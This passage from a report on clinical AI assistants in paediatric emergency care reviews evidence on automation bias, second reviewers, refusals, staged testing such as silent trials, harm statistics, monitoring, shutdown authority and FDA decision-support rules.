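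These numbers give only weak support for that conclusion. The 153 physicians were split into eight groups of about 19, so 19 percentage points is about four people. The definition of deference is also loose. Without help, the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, and each physician saw two or three wrong suggestions from the AI. A physician who ignored the AI completely would have about a three-in-four chance of getting all of those cases wrong, and could then be counted as deferential.

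The study's more reassuring result is that wrong advice hardly reduced physicians' accuracy. The same low baseline weakens this result, because accuracy that was already very low could not fall much further.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) directly measured how many errors people catch. They asked 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with AI assistance. Everyone read that the AI was 96% accurate. It was actually right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the picture of each sound also stopped matching the audio, as a further clue.

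Every AI answer in the last block was wrong, so a participant's accuracy there equals the share of errors they caught. Participants who saw the AI's answer first caught 65%, and those who committed to their own answer first caught 52%. The researchers had expected the reverse. With 24 people in each group, the gap on its own could be due to chance, but answering first did not give the expected protection.

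Participants who answered first stayed about as accurate in their unaided answers throughout, but became less confident in them. Schlicker and colleagues suspect that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. Hospitals should probably monitor an assistant separately rather than rely on doctors to notice during ordinary work that it is failing.

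### Forced pauses and written reasons

Asking reviewers for their own answer first is one kind of cognitive forcing, which means making people stop and think before they can accept advice. Other kinds are delaying the advice, asking why it might be wrong, and asking for a written reason.

Cognitive forcing functions reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations did in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). But participants preferred and trusted the less demanding designs, even though they performed worse with them. The forcing functions mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the same trade-off. Users often found the designs that most reduced overreliance frustrating, complex or cumbersome.

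Results from clinical tasks are less encouraging. In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) gave doctors vignettes written to provoke reasoning errors, with or without a debiasing exercise. The study did not involve AI. The exercise did not improve accuracy, although participants believed it worked. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. None of the three forcing methods reduced the influence of biased AI recommendations.

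*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites ophthalmologists who disliked having to justify some of their decisions to a decision support system because this added to their work.

A short pause on each question adds up across a department. For example, pausing for ten seconds on each of 10,000 answers would take about 28 hours in total, and spending 20 seconds typing a reason for each would take about 56. The time might be worthwhile if people used it to check the answers. But a doctor on the thirtieth question of a shift may just type "as per guideline", and a nurse using the Kenyan newborn assistant could acknowledge a recommendation without reading it.

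A department could limit the annoyance by having the software pause only for answers that would lead to fewer tests, an early discharge or a high-risk drug. The febrile baby's doctor might then have to enter the baby's exact age in days before the software accepted "no lumbar puncture". The baby's age is a definite fact, and using the wrong age band is a likely source of error.

### Showing the exact passage

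Another approach is to make checking quicker. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than solving the task. A link to a 40-page PDF doesn't meet that condition, but a single quoted line with the age band, the date and any footnotes might, since a doctor can read it in perhaps ten seconds.

Even a short passage can mislead, as CORA's citations seem to have done. The display should therefore include the conditions under which the passage applies. If "29 to 60 days" appears in large type above the recommendation and "patient: 24 days" beside it, the doctor does not have to look for the mismatch.

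Visible sources also make physicians trust a model's answers more, whether or not the answers are right. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians judged the answers OpenAI's o3 gave to 315 cases, with and without tools such as guideline search and clinical calculators. They judged the reasoning with tools trustworthy in 84% of cases. In one of these, a retrieved guideline had led the model to choose verapamil instead of adenosine, which is dangerous for a patient with poorly controlled asthma. But the physicians also ranked some wrong answers highest. They said which answers they would adopt but didn't treat anyone, so the study is better evidence about trust than about how many errors review catches.

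Any assistance takes time to read. In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, AI findings added 15 seconds to a junior radiologist's median reading time per scan and 14 seconds to a senior's. Reading a quoted line from a guideline might take an emergency doctor a similar amount of extra time, though reading a scan is a different task.

### A second reviewer

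A hospital can also ask a second clinician or a pharmacist to check high-risk answers. The best evidence comes from emergency care without AI. In *Effect of Systematic Physician Cross-checking on Reducing Adverse Events* (2018), physicians in six French emergency departments briefly presented their cases to a colleague three times a day for comment. Among 1,680 adults, the rate of adverse events, including near misses, was 10.7% with standard care and 6.4% with cross-checking. The relative reduction in preventable serious events was smaller, at 29%, and could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −18% to 57%).

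Cross-checking prevented one adverse event for every 24 patients. If two doctors each spent two minutes discussing every patient, preventing one event would take 96 minutes of doctors' time. Many departments would accept spending this time, but most of the prevented events were near misses.

The value of a second check depends on whether the second person makes different mistakes. An illustrative calculation starts with 10,000 answers, 2% of them wrong, and a first reviewer who catches 65% of the errors, the better of the two rates in the heart-sound experiment:

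wrong answers: 10,000 × 0.02 = 200

left after one reviewer: 200 × 0.35 = 70

left after a second, independent reviewer: 70 × 0.35 ≈ 25

It is a strong assumption that the two reviewers miss errors independently, because many of the 70 errors that got past the first reviewer will be convincing ones, with a genuine citation to a passage on the right subject. If the same citations mislead the second reviewer, nearly all 70 errors will remain, whereas a second reviewer who caught 30% of them would leave 49.

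If each check takes 30 seconds, a second look at all 10,000 answers takes about 83 hours. An independent reviewer would catch about 45 more errors in that time, or one for every hour and 50 minutes of work. A reviewer who was misled by the citation and caught only three more would spend almost 28 hours on each. Limiting second checks to the 500 riskiest answers would take about four hours in total.

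To make the second review nearly independent, the department should give the reviewer the question without the assistant's answer. A pharmacist who is given "adrenaline for anaphylaxis, 12 kg" and works out the dose from the hospital's formulary can catch both a misplaced decimal point and a wrong route. If the request is instead "0.12 mg, please confirm", the pharmacist will probably confirm the multiplication and may not ask about the route. The French physicians heard each case from the colleague treating the patient, so their checks were not fully independent either.

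Language models acting as second reviewers are similarly influenced by the first opinion. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases from each workflow. The model's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 3% of cases when the model had not seen the physician's answer and in 48% when it had, even though it was instructed to disregard that answer. A doctor who asks "I think this is viral, do you agree?" may therefore get their own view repeated back instead of an independent opinion. The software could avoid this by sending the model the case first and the doctor's view only after the model has replied.

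Several models can check one another with little extra work for the clinician. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), who had earlier planted errors in ChatGPT's advice to physicians in Pakistan, tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. As in the earlier trial, one group saw the recommendations alone. The other group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged across three models from other companies.

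The group shown traffic-light warnings, which take a second or two to read, scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group without them (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier trial, planted errors had lowered scores by about 14 points, so the warnings may recover roughly half the loss, though the trials used different models and are hard to compare.

The planted errors probably made this method look more effective than it is. The researchers had inserted them into ChatGPT's answer, so there was no reason for the other three models to produce the same errors. When a model errs on its own because a guideline is ambiguous or out of date, other models trained on much the same text may make the same mistake, and the method would then show a green light for a wrong answer.

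### Fixed calculators and refusals

A hospital can use a fixed calculator for doses instead of the language model. The calculator multiplies the child's weight by a pharmacy-approved dose per kilogram and applies a maximum, so the same inputs always give the same result. This prevents the model's decimal-point errors rather than relying on a nurse to notice them. Entering a weight also takes less time than reading a paragraph.

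The remaining errors are in the inputs. If someone types 21 kg instead of 12 kg, the calculator gives 0.21 mg of adrenaline instead of 0.12 mg, and the 0.5 mg maximum does not catch the error. Checking weight against age would catch it in a two-year-old, because few children that age weigh 21 kg. The calculator also cannot detect whether the child has anaphylaxis or is in cardiac arrest, which requires a different route.

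A language model can pass the numbers to a calculator itself, as o3 could in the study of tools and trust. But it could still pick the wrong drug or read an old weight from the record. The software is safer if it shows the weight, drug, indication and route beside the result and has the nurse confirm each one.

An assistant can also keep errors from reaching a reviewer by refusing to answer. It should refuse, for example, when asked about the 70-day-old whom the febrile infant guideline does not cover. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) proposes that refusals spare expert users from having to decide repeatedly whether to trust an answer, and so make them more willing to accept the answers they do get. Greater acceptance would help only if the assistant refused the questions it was likely to get wrong.

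Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* notes that an AI tool for virtual urgent care declined to advise about a fifth of the time, even though the study had selected simple complaints. Suppose an assistant refuses 2,000 of 10,000 questions, and answering them would have produced 100 of its 200 errors. The reviewer who catches 65% of errors then misses 35 instead of 70.

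Clinicians have to look up the 2,000 refused questions. At two minutes each, this takes 67 hours, or nearly two hours for each error avoided. Refusing reduces errors only if clinicians get fewer than 35 of those answers wrong, an error rate below 1.75%. A doctor with a good reference book might manage that for common adult questions. The assistant should refuse rare neonatal questions and name the person to call.

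### The dispute over human override

All these arrangements assume that human review improves the final decision. Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla dispute this in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 essay in *JAMA*. They argue that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians at a task, physicians who correct its output will tend to make that output worse.

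*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical. It found that people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but that adding a person lowered performance when the AI was better. The essay also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform medical AI alone. The essay attributes these results to distrust of algorithms, which is strongest among highly trained experts, and to the loss of skill that comes from relying on a tool.

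Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. These interests are a reason to check the argument in *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) carefully, but the argument does not depend on them. The paper acknowledges that AI alone can outperform people who have access to it on complex reasoning tasks, but notes that such tests do not cover the breadth of clinical practice.

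The argument comes down to two rates: how often reviewers correct wrong answers and how often they spoil right ones. Review reduces the number of errors only if

share wrong × share of wrong answers corrected > share right × share of right answers spoiled

If 2% of answers are wrong and the reviewer corrects 65% of those, review fixes 1.3% of all answers. Review then does more harm than good if the reviewer spoils more than about 1.3% of the right answers, or one in 75.

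CORA's users fell far short of that standard. They ended up wrong in 10.4% of the decisions where CORA was right, and right in only 34% of those where it was wrong. At those rates, physicians reviewing 10,000 answers, 2% of them wrong, would correct about 67 errors and introduce about 1,020. Similarly, participants in the first block of the heart-sound experiment scored 81% with an AI that was right 90% of the time.

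However, these participants were answering questions themselves, and a reviewer whose job is to look for reasons to stop an answer might interfere much less. Having physicians answer before they see the tool's answer protects a good clinician from a poor tool, but it also gives them a reason to defend their own answer, which can prevent a weaker clinician from benefiting from a good tool.

Supporters of human review reply partly with an argument about responsibility. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports the view of two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, that however accurate AI becomes, it cannot weigh a patient's circumstances, accept risk or take responsibility for the outcome. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, doubts that anyone with chest pain wants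 a language model to treat them in the emergency room.

A doctor can take responsibility for following a reliable tool, much as they do for trusting a laboratory result. So although a family may reasonably want a named person to be responsible for a decision, that doesn't show the person should second-guess every answer the tool gives.

Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, concedes more than most. He expects AI to become able to turn a messy real case into an accurate summary of the problem, but thinks the essay neglects physicians' work beyond diagnosing and choosing treatment. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, sees medicine's decades of work on quality improvement as a reason for caution. The essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulated cases.

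The stronger practical reply is that some information never reaches the model. In Seoul, the toddlers whom nurses triaged as most urgent had records that looked unremarkable. A nurse who overrules an assistant because a baby is grey and floppy adds a fact the model lacked, while a doctor who overrules it because the advice feels wrong may add only noise. The simulated cases gave clinicians and the model the same text, so they could not measure overrides based on information the model lacked. A department could ask clinicians to name the finding behind an override, but this would have to be quick. If overriding takes effort and accepting takes one click, clinicians will accept more errors.

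Human review also helps with rare failures, though only to a limited extent. When the heart-sound AI failed completely, participants still caught half to two-thirds of its errors, but few realised that it was failing.

An assistant's average accuracy can hide a weak area. For example, 2% of all its answers might be wrong, but 10% of those about newborns. If a reviewer corrects 65% of the errors about newborns, they can wrongly change up to 7% of the right answers before review adds more errors than it removes. Review is therefore worth more for newborns than for routine adult questions, provided that the reviewer knows newborns well enough to correct the errors.

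### Matching the arrangement to the task

When a doctor looks up a threshold, such as the age at which a lumbar puncture becomes optional, asking for their own answer first wastes time because they usually don't have one. The assistant should show the exact passage, its date and its age limits, and refuse to answer if the child falls outside those limits. Asking for the child's age in days adds a few seconds and prevents the error most likely to matter. Having a second person check the answer is rarely worth the wait, unless the answer would lead the team to omit a test in a very young infant.

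Doses should be calculated with a fixed calculator that has a maximum dose and a check of weight against age. The language model can find the protocol but should not generate the dose. For drugs where a tenfold error could kill, a second nurse or a pharmacist should work out the dose from the weight and the indication without seeing the first result. The second calculation might take half a minute, and the team can prepare common emergency doses in advance.

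**Deciding on discharge.** By this point the doctor has examined the child, and an extra minute adds little to a stay of several hours. It makes sense for the doctor to record a decision before consulting the assistant, mainly because this preserves what the doctor saw at the bedside. The experimental evidence that it catches more errors is a lesser reason. If the assistant disagrees with the decision, a senior doctor should hear the examination findings before the assistant's advice.

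A department might also let either the doctor or the assistant hold up a discharge. If each missed 5% of the children who needed to stay, and their errors were independent, together they would miss 0.25%. But if each also wrongly held back 10% of the children who could go home, together they would hold back 19%. In practice, a misleading record or an early, mild illness can lead both to make the same mistake, so they would miss more than 0.25% of the children who needed to stay.

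**Resuscitation.** Mastrianni and colleagues tested AI support for treating seriously injured children, using timed vignettes with a spoken commentary. Surgeons, emergency staff and critical care staff decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Each participant worked with no AI support, with a running summary of the findings, and with the summary followed by a recommendation. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

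The summary with a recommendation raised the odds of a correct decision by 80% (odds ratio 1.80, 95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70) and took no extra time. The summary alone had no clear effect. However, in 103 of the 306 decisions with a correct recommendation, the clinician had moved on before it appeared. Clinicians who had already chosen a wrong answer when they saw a correct recommendation switched to the right one in only 15 of 66 cases (23%). When the recommendation was wrong, clinicians kept 29 of 31 right answers.

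Late advice was therefore fairly harmless but often useless. Earlier advice would reach more clinicians, but it would rest on less information and could anchor the team before anyone had finished examining the child. Clinicians have no time in those minutes for a forced pause, a written reason or a typed question. It is safer to do the review beforehand, by having pharmacists and senior staff approve the dose charts and algorithms on the wall. If a team also uses an assistant, someone other than the team leader should read its advice and speak up only when it contradicts the plan.

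## Testing in stages before and after release

After choosing an arrangement for human review, a department still has to test whether it works with its own guidelines, staff and patients. It can do this in five stages, starting with those where a mistake can't affect a child.

| Stage | Question it answers | Who sees the assistant's answers | Results that should stop progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on local guidelines and past cases | Does the assistant find and apply the department's own rules? | Testers only | Any wrong dose, route or age band on a fixed list of critical questions |
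| Silent trial | Is it as accurate on current patients? | Reviewers who are not treating the patients | A clear drop from the first stage, or one group of children for whom it fails |
| Supervised pilot | Can clinicians use it safely at work? | A few trained clinicians, with a second person checking high-risk answers | A serious error that gets past both people |
| Controlled trial | Do patients do better or worse with it? | Clinicians working with the tool | More harm with the tool than a limit agreed beforehand |
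| Monitored routine use | Is it still as good as it was? | All clinicians | A failed critical question, or an error rate above the agreed limit |

The department should write down the limits before each stage begins, because people who have spent months on a project will find reasons to excuse a bad result. *Accelerating health system innovation* describes how Duke's innovation institute sets performance targets against standard practice before it builds a model. The institute also measures the work a tool creates, such as the number of alerts per shift and the time each one takes.

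### Local guidelines and past cases

The department can choose the hardest cases only in the first stage. Testers can ask about the same febrile baby at 21 and 22 days, then at 28 and 29, to see whether the assistant's advice changes at the same ages as the guideline's. They should type some questions as carelessly as a hurried doctor might, and ask each question several times because the answers can vary.

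*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* requires stress tests with unsuitable inputs, such as scans distorted by metal, before a tool leaves the silent stage. For a guideline assistant, these inputs could include a weight in pounds, a missing age or a 70-day-old whom no approved guideline covers. These tests can be run before the silent stage begins.

The finished record of a past case often contains the diagnosis, so testers should give the assistant only what the doctor knew when the question arose.

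### Silent trials

A silent trial at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto uncovered a failure that tests on past cases had missed. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that read ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys and predicted which had an obstruction that would need surgery. On past cases it scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran it silently on new patients, and the score fell to 0.50. The model classed all 523 kidneys as obstructed, although 387 were not.

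The new patients were younger, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the score only to 0.51. The main fault was in the image files, because the original images were processed JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the score rose to 0.85. The team then retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, in which it scored 0.91, detected 97% of the obstructions and correctly cleared 54% of the other kidneys.

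Even then, only about one in five of its warnings was right. The 711 observations came from 202 patients, 28 of whom had an obstruction, so the 97% is also less certain than it looks. A guideline assistant could fail for a similarly mundane reason, such as the hospital's document system starting to export flow charts in a new format.

The mix of patients can also change. In *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients*, 10.1% of the chest X-rays in the silent trial came before a deterioration, compared with 20.3% in the older test set. If a model detected 80% of deteriorations and gave a false alarm for 20% of the other X-rays, about half of its alarms would be right in the older set, but fewer than a third in the silent trial.

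Great Ormond Street Hospital in London also ran a silent trial, according to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*. A model predicted how long each child would stay across 1,052 admissions to the hospital's heart services in the first half of 2024, and the hospital kept the predictions hidden. It could check each prediction when the child went home. A guideline assistant's answers can't be checked against an outcome in this way, so experts have to judge them one by one.

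Getting realistic questions is harder still, because doctors won't keep typing questions into a system that never replies. A department could send questions from its existing guideline search to the assistant in the background. This would test only part of what happens in use, because people type shorter questions into a search box and the assistant can't ask for details such as the baby's age in days. The department also needs a rule for what reviewers do if a hidden answer reveals that a child is about to get the wrong drug. They should phone the ward, even though that spoils the case for the study.

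*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical scores, but far fewer checked the outputs against the patients' actual clinical condition. The review found no formal guidelines for running such trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* reports that an international project, CANAIRI, is writing them. The project's leader, Melissa McCradden, wants silent trials to become compulsory.

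### The supervised pilot and DECIDE-AI

In a supervised pilot, clinicians see the answers and can act on them. DECIDE-AI is a checklist for reporting this kind of small, early study in live care. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) developed it with 151 experts from 18 countries and published it as *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*. It has 17 AI-specific items and ten that would apply to most studies. It does not apply to silent trials, and large comparative trials have their own guideline.

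Under the checklist, researchers should report the exact version of the tool, the training users received and how often they used it. They should list each change to the tool during the study, with its date and reason. They should also report errors and their apparent causes, how often clinicians departed from the tool's advice and why, and how users' performance changed with practice.

Vasey and colleagues treat clinicians as participants alongside patients, because a clinician's experience can affect how well the tool works. They consider a comparison group optional, since a pilot is usually too small to show a benefit. They also allow a team to improve the tool during a pilot if it does so safely and reports the changes. In a controlled trial, such changes can make the result impossible to interpret.

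The experts left trust off the checklist because there is no accepted way to measure it. Vasey and colleagues still consider trust important for deciding when a later trial should start collecting data. For example, use of the emergency assistant SHAKED fell from 68% to 30% in four weeks, so a trial that began on the first day of use would partly have measured users' initial interest in a new tool.

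*Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) describes the SHAKED study as a "DECIDE-AI stage 1 evaluation". Hospitals should not treat this label as proof that the system is safe. Vasey and colleagues warn that following the DECIDE-AI checklist does not show that a study's methods were good.

Researchers may also skip the most useful checklist items. In *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues (2025) scored 19 studies of AI for glaucoma, a common eye disease. On average, the studies reported 85% of the general items but only 30% of those specific to AI. About half of the studies could not have followed the checklist because they came out before it, but a hospital that wanted to copy their methods would still have lacked the details.

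### The controlled trial

A single department rarely has enough patients to run a controlled trial alone. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) reports a trial in four paediatric emergency departments of software that predicted which children would develop septic shock. The trial ran for five ten-week periods and used a stepped-wedge design, in which every department starts without the tool and they switch to it at different times, in random order.

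Introducing the tool to departments at different times suits a tool that staff can't easily disregard from one patient to the next, and every department eventually gets it. But more patients are treated with the tool towards the end of the trial. If the winter wave of chest infections ended at the same time, children would do better for reasons unrelated to the tool. The analysis therefore has to compare departments with and without the tool during the same weeks.

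Fifty weeks is also a long time to keep a language model unchanged. Unless the vendor guarantees the hospital access to one version for that long, the trial will average the results of several versions. Hautz, Marcin and colleagues, who studied computerised diagnostic support in emergency departments, say randomised trials in routine practice are scarce. A department that can't join one could reasonably limit the assistant to tasks in which a second person can quickly catch an error.

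### The statistics of rare harm

In the trial of discharge documents, none of the 58 final records that began as model drafts had a seriously consequential discrepancy. By the 3 ÷ n rule that also applies to error rates, the true rate could still be well above zero. The rule comes from the chance of seeing no events in n patients, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if p is the true rate. The upper 95% limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

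(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 58 records, 3 ÷ 58 is about 5%. So the trial can't rule out a serious discrepancy in one record out of 20. To rule out a rate of one in 1,000, a hospital would need about 3,000 children and no events at all. A single event raises the number considerably:

| Harmful events seen | Upper 95% limit | Children needed to rule out 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ n | about 3,000 |
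| 1 | 4.7 ÷ n | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ n | about 6,300 |

A fairly safe tool can easily fail a test that allows no events. If the true rate is one in 3,000, a third of the limit, the chance of seeing no events in 3,000 children is only 37%. The hospital should therefore plan for a larger study from the start.

The calculation also assumes that follow-up finds every harm. If it finds only half of them, the limit doubles to 6 ÷ n. The calculation works best for harms that clearly come from the tool, such as an overdose copied from its answer. Doctors miss some cases of meningitis without any assistant, so only a comparison group can show whether they miss more with the tool.

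Splitting the results by age multiplies the number of children needed. To rule out a harm rate of one in 1,000 in each of five age bands, a hospital needs 3,000 children per band, or 15,000 in total. For 95% confidence in all five limits at once, it needs about 4,600 per band, or 23,000 in total. These totals assume bands of equal size. If newborns make up 1% of patients, the hospital needs 300,000 patients to include 3,000 newborns. A department with 50,000 patients a year would need six years, even if staff consulted the assistant about every child. A single department therefore can't establish an assistant's safety for newborns by waiting to see whether harm occurs. It has to rely mostly on the deliberately difficult questions in the first stage and on pooling data with other hospitals.

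An error rate has a similar margin of uncertainty. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled SHAKED outputs appropriate, which gives an exact 95% interval of 94.6% to 99.97%. The usual textbook formula is unsuitable here because it gives an impossible upper limit of 101%. In a department that asked 40 questions a day, the lower figure would mean about two inappropriate answers a day, and the upper figure about one every three months. The sample is compatible with both rates, though a hospital would probably accept only the second.

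### Measuring the clinicians

The assistant's error rate measures how many wrong answers reach clinicians, but the department also needs to know how many remain after their review. Yesil recommends comparing the model's unedited output with the final record. In the discharge trial, 20 of the 44 unsupported additions and wrongly expanded abbreviations (45%) survived review, which a count of edits would not have revealed.

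A hospital testing a guideline assistant compares the assistant's answer with the order that followed. If the answer was 1.2 mg of adrenaline and the nurse gave 0.12 mg, human review caught the error. The hospital has to store the original answer, the model version and the retrieved passages, because it can't reliably recreate them later. Assessors should judge the answer before seeing what the clinician did.

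This audit doesn't show what the clinician would have decided alone. In a random 5% of uses, the software could prompt the clinician for a provisional answer before showing the assistant's. With 10,000 questions a year, the hospital would collect 500 provisional answers. If the assistant were wrong in 20 of those cases (4%) and the clinician's provisional answer were right in half of the 20, the hospital would have only ten cases a year for measuring how often clinicians keep a right answer after seeing wrong advice.

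Planted errors provide more data. They should be used only in simulated cases, and staff should know that the department runs such checks from time to time. The results are still rough. If staff catch 16 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate is 56% to 94%. Staff will also be more alert in a simulation than on a shift, so the measured rate is probably higher than the rate in practice.

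Logs can also record how often clinicians open the sources. The most useful figure is the share of sources opened for high-risk answers, such as advice to omit a test in a young infant. If that share is low, clinicians may be accepting these answers unchecked, but a high share is only weak evidence of checking because clinicians can open a source without reading it.

### New versions, revised guidelines and falling feedback

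A tool's safety record applies only to the version that was in use when the data were collected. A hospital that uses an assistant for 3,000 children a year and gets a new model every four months will use each version with only about 1,000 children. If none of them is harmed, the hospital can rule out a harm rate of about one in 333 or higher, but not a lower one. The contract should therefore prevent the vendor from changing the model without notice and let the hospital return to the previous version.

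Before each change, the department can put the same questions to the old and new versions. Even if the total score rises, somebody should read every answer that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. A rise from 285 to 291 correct answers out of 300, for example, could mean ten corrected answers and four new errors. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar routine for clinical summaries, which classifies each error, compares successive versions and assesses the possible harm. The researchers work for Tortus AI, which has its own software for writing clinical documents. After the comparison, the new version can run silently beside the old one for a few weeks.

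Patients and hospital practice change over time, which can cause a model's performance to drift. *Optimising retraining frequency for a paediatric emergency department admission prediction model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) studies this drift and how often to retrain a model, using 409,307 visits to Perth Children's Hospital over six years. Saleem and colleagues list weak plans for monitoring drift among the persistent problems with emergency AI tools.

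The most predictable change for a guideline assistant is a revised guideline. Each document in the store needs a named owner and a review date. When the rule for febrile infants changes, for example, the owner should remove the old text, correct the expected answers to the affected test questions and run those questions again. The wall charts and dose calculators have to change on the same day, or staff will get two different answers.

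Because feedback dwindles after a pilot, Griot and colleagues recommend automated monitoring. A department can also have experts review a random sample of answers each month, with extra answers about newborns. Suppose that 4% of answers are normally wrong and that eight or more errors in a sample of 100 set off an alarm. There would be a false alarm about once every 21 months. If the error rate doubled to 8%, the alarm would catch the change in the first month just over half the time. A sudden failure needs a faster check, such as a few questions with known answers that the software runs every hour.

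### Loss of skill and downtime

Trainees who always ask the assistant may not learn to manage without it, which would also weaken human review. Suppose the assistant gives 100 wrong answers, and clinicians working alone would be right in 50 of those cases. If they keep their right answer 65% of the time, they stop about 32 errors. If their unaided knowledge declines so that they would be right in only 40 cases, they stop 26, even though they defer to the assistant no more than before.

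Every six months, the department can test trainees on written cases without the assistant and compare their scores with those of earlier trainees at the same point in their training. It has to collect the first scores before the assistant is introduced. A decline in scores could have causes other than the assistant, such as a change in the curriculum, but it would justify giving trainees some shifts without the assistant.

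Those shifts also prepare staff for outages. The approved dose charts should stay on the wall, and staff should know how long to wait for an answer before turning to them. A partial failure is more dangerous than a blank screen, because if the document search stops working but the model keeps replying from its training, the answers may look almost normal. The software should therefore refuse to answer when the search fails.

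### Who can switch it off

The senior doctor or the nurse in charge of the shift should be able to switch the assistant off for the whole department without asking the vendor or a manager. A pharmacist should be able to disable only the drug advice, so that staff can respond to a dosing error without losing the other functions. The assistant should also shut down automatically if it fails the hourly test questions, because few participants in the heart-sound experiment noticed that their AI was failing.

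Switching the assistant back on should be harder than switching it off. A clinical safety lead who is not responsible for the project's success should first find out what went wrong, check whether any child received the faulty advice, and repeat the critical questions. The department should practise the shutdown during the pilot, including on a night shift, when the people who installed the software are not at work.

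## Law and professional guidance on time-critical and paediatric use

A hospital that tests an assistant in these stages may be the first organisation other than the developer to do so. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale, but since 2016 the law has exempted some decision-support software. Whether a guideline assistant is exempt depends largely on whether a clinician can check its advice before acting on it.

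### Four conditions in American law

The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 takes software out of the legal definition of a medical device if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory instruments or patient monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
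3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

The exemption covers only software for health professionals. If the same assistant answered a parent's question about a baby's fever, it would count as a medical device. The health secretary can also withdraw the exemption from software that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

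FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the conditions. It is guidance, so a company may take a different approach that satisfies the statute. For the fourth condition, the agency recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended users and patients, the information the software needs, and the method behind the advice. It also recommends that the output flag missing or unexpected data. For the febrile baby, that would mean showing the guideline's date, the age band the assistant applied, and a warning if nobody had entered a procalcitonin result.

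Developers should also describe their validation studies well enough for clinicians to see which patient groups the software has not been tested on. These would often include newborns.

In one of the FDA's examples, software that ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies fails the fourth condition, partly because the user cannot get the full reports of those studies. By the same reasoning, a literature assistant that bases its advice on a paywalled paper might also fail.

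The fourth condition concerns what clinicians can check, and a vendor does not have to prove that they check it. An assistant could meet the condition even if its citations misled doctors, as CORA's sometimes seemed to.

### What the FDA changed in 2026

Under the FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, software that supported time-critical decisions could not meet the third condition, according to JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*. NAMSA's *FDA Releases Long-Awaited Final Guidance for Clinical Decision Support Software* adds that the agency considered both urgency and the level of automation, and that it warned that automation bias may occur when software gives a single answer instead of a list of options.

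The agency replaced that guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version on 29 January to delete a leftover reference to time-critical decisions. In a presentation titled *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) confirm that urgency is no longer part of the third condition but still counts under the fourth. Under the guidance, software for a critical, time-sensitive task does not meet the fourth condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. Since software must meet all four conditions, removing urgency from the third did not exempt any urgent tools.

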